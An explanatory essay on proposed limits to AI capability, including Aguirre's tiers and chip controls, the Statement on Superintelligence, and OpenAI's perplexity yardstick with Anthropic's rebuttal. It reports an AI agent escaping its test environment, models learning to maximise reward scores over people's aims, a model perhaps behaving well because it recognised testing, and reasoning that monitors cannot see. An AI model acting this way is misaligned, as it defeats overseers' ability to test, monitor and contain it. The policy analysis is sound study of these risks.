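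The closest thing to an experiment is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI and international politics. TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play it in Paris. The players were divided into rival teams and believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain unimaginable wealth and power. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. In a later turn, with human-level AI within reach, no team put any resources into safety research. One team then released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

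The game's designers think powerful AI is near and probably dangerous and built that view into the rules, so the ending is weak evidence about the real world. The players' behaviour is somewhat more informative, because they chose to race once they believed the prize was decisive. A better test would be to have other groups play the same game with a prize that rivals could match within a year. If those groups spent more on safety and didn't interfere with the chip trade, that would be some evidence that the threshold people have in mind changes how hard they race.

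## Proposals to stop at or near the human level

The human level can also be a limit that developers agree not to pass. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop AI before it matches top experts at nearly everything. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published in October 2025, would stop it before it clearly surpasses everyone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would let AI surpass people, but they would limit how far and raise that limit in stages.

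### Aguirre's levels

In *Chapter 4* of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ so much at any kind of mental work that no single human level exists. He adds that intelligence has many dimensions, so even if we fixed a human level for each, AI would be far above some and below others. He still thinks people need names for the levels that matter to society, and he uses four for general-purpose AI, with examples from early 2025.

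| Level | What the system can do | His examples | What he would do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Tasks at about the average human level, sometimes better | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 | Manage it |
| Expert-competitive | Most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with extra tools, in a few fields | Manage it |
| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level, without help | None | Prevent it |
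| Superintelligence | More than people can do even collectively | None | Prevent it |

For the lowest level, Aguirre's table refers to the average human, but his text refers to the typical professional. This ambiguity matters less in his proposal than it would in a forecast, because he doesn't set his limit at that level.

His strictest rules are for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures is extremely able but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for each instruction is general but not very autonomous. He prefers "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems and human-competitive general ones, with guaranteed human control.

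Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, of the same essay, wants the definition of anything prohibited to be as crisp as possible, and wants inspectors to be able to check compliance. Ability is hard to define crisply, so he puts a lot of weight on computing hardware, which is scarce and easy to count. AI chips could have built-in security features, like those that make a stolen phone useless to the thief. A regulator could then do several things:

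- find out where a chip is, and shut it off in the wrong place
- let it connect only to approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster
- license a fixed amount of computation, after which the owner needs new permission
- limit how fast a model runs

The weakness of this approach is that the limit on computation has to keep falling to hold ability constant, because the same amount of computation produces a more capable system every year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York use that number in their AI safety laws to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. Even the lower threshold would soon be out of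 date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years.

### A ban on superintelligence only

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The campaign group ControlAI makes a similar demand in *Superintelligent AI*, arguing that such systems could cause human extinction.

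This is a superhuman threshold with nearly full coverage. Everything below it would remain legal, including systems that meet most of the definitions of AGI described earlier. That probably makes the ban easier to support, since people wouldn't have to give up better medicines or coding assistants.

The Statement doesn't include a test for superintelligence, and a ban on development needs one that works before a system is built. Regulators would have to forecast what a training run will produce, or use an imperfect proxy such as computation.

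A law banning "superintelligence" would also need its own definition of the word. In September, the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, so a ban that relied on official American usage would cover every AI system.

### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. It contains the principles that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

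Constantin reported that the first of these thresholds should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. People would then supervise the models as well as being the standard of comparison. A model that outperformed every mathematician could stay below the threshold if people could follow its work, while a less able model might be above it if it concealed what it was doing.

The phrase "relative to people" is a problem because Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow. If those abilities include what people can do with AI's help, each new model raises the limit on the next one.

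Altman and Brockman haven't proposed a level for the first limit, a body to check it or a penalty for breaking it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is accurate for now, though OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. According to Constantin, the company temporarily halted work on its strongest models after an AI agent got out of its test environment in September. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had "a real competitive cost", which is why they want shared rules. A developer that ignored a limit while its rivals kept to it would gain ground on them.

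### What perplexity measures

They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a program predicts text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed it eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text.

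Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and predicts the next four words, one at a time. It assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 to the words that actually follow. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. For these three models, the natural logarithms are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

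overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. If these are natural logarithms, uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Many tokens are only pieces of words, so the numbers are lower than they would be for whole words.

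Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that new skills appeared as the score fell, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model would nearly reach that range, so developers may have little time to agree on a limit above it.

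Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Perplexity is attractive because it summarises many abilities in one number and can still track improvement after models score 100% on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, when a model may learn dangerous behaviour.

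### Comparing the scores

Developers can't yet compare their scores with one another. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the scores fall. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits up text. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token with a probability of 1/8, while another splits it into three tokens with a probability of 1/2 each. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 2. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would remove this difference. Developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

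Comparing models with people is harder. Volunteers could also assign probabilities to the next word, and the median volunteer's score would be a kind of average-human threshold. But it would measure how well people guess other people's wording, which has little to do with being a good surgeon or engineer. The first stage of a language model's training consists almost entirely of this task, which people rarely practise, so models that are worse than people at most jobs could easily have better scores. A cap at the human score might therefore ban some ordinary chatbots.

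The alternative is to set the limit at the loss where finished models match people at real work. That requires a dependable relationship between loss and ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

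The most basic problem is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers' software rewards good results. The table uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
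|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz, who supports perplexity as one measure among several, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. However, METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index.

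Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their models score worse. They normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. If they changed that schedule, the model would have a higher loss but could still be just as capable after reinforcement learning. They would lose almost no business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a model's score on a broad index of abilities, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors are more likely to notice.

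The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous by pushing developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's results for four models that had similar training after pretraining. The largest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 for misaligned behaviour and the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, where lower is better.

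Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too.

Kaplan's first two objections are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes "other measurements". Kaplan isn't obviously arguing in his company's interest, because a limit based on the index would probably restrict Anthropic first. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. But the index ranks models against one another, so it would need a human score before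 anyone could use it to limit AI relative to people.

### Which ability should the limit apply to?

AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so a limit has to specify whether it applies to a system's best ability, its worst or some average. The Statement on Superintelligence in effect applies its limit to the worst, since it covers only systems that outperform everyone at essentially everything. A system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research but poor at planning a holiday could remain legal. A developer could also leave a few weaknesses in place to stay under the limit.

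Perplexity is an average over all the text in the test. Suppose 1% of that text is about breaking into computers, and a new model cuts its loss on that part from 0.8 to 0.4. Its overall loss falls by only 0.004, about a seventh of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. A large gain in a dangerous skill could therefore barely change the score.

Aguirre's rule handles uneven abilities better, because a system can be superhuman at one thing without breaking the rule. However, the rule needs a threshold for each of its three properties, and autonomy is easy to add later. A short program that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions makes a model that waits for instructions much more autonomous. A regulator would therefore have to judge what users could turn a model into, as well as how its developer sells it.

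### Do the limits cover copies?

A limit on each system's ability would still let its owner run millions of copies. Perplexity doesn't reflect the number of copies, because a model has the same score whether one copy is running or ten million. A cap might even increase the number, since a company that couldn't train a better model would have more chips free to run the one it had.

The effect of the Statement depends on what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues suspect that millions of fast human-level systems working together would amount to superintelligence. If so, and if the whole group counts as one system, a ban on superintelligence would also limit how many human-level systems could work together. If each copy counts separately, all of them would be legal. Aguirre's definition fits better with counting the group as one system, because his superintelligence can outperform people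 through speed as well as quality.

His chip controls are the only part of the three proposals that could directly limit the number of copies. Suppose a company's hardware can run 10,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at a hundred times human speed. A speed limit would rule out the 100 fast copies but still allow the 10,000 slower ones. A licence to use only half of the hardware's computation would halve the number of copies at either speed. But the allowance would have to shrink as models needed less computation to run, for the same reason that a limit on training would.

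Anthropic's alternative is to measure effects as well as ability. Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of the work people still do, in addition to the capability index and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual test scores. Measuring AI's contribution to research captures the speed-up whether it comes from one brilliant system or a million average ones, so it deals with both uneven abilities and copies. It wouldn't detect a million copies used for cyberattacks or to replace office workers.

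It is also imprecise. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. If developers had agreed to stop at 2, nobody could have said whether Anthropic had broken the agreement. Better access would help, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Kaplan also suggests that developers wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research, to give the evaluators time to examine it.
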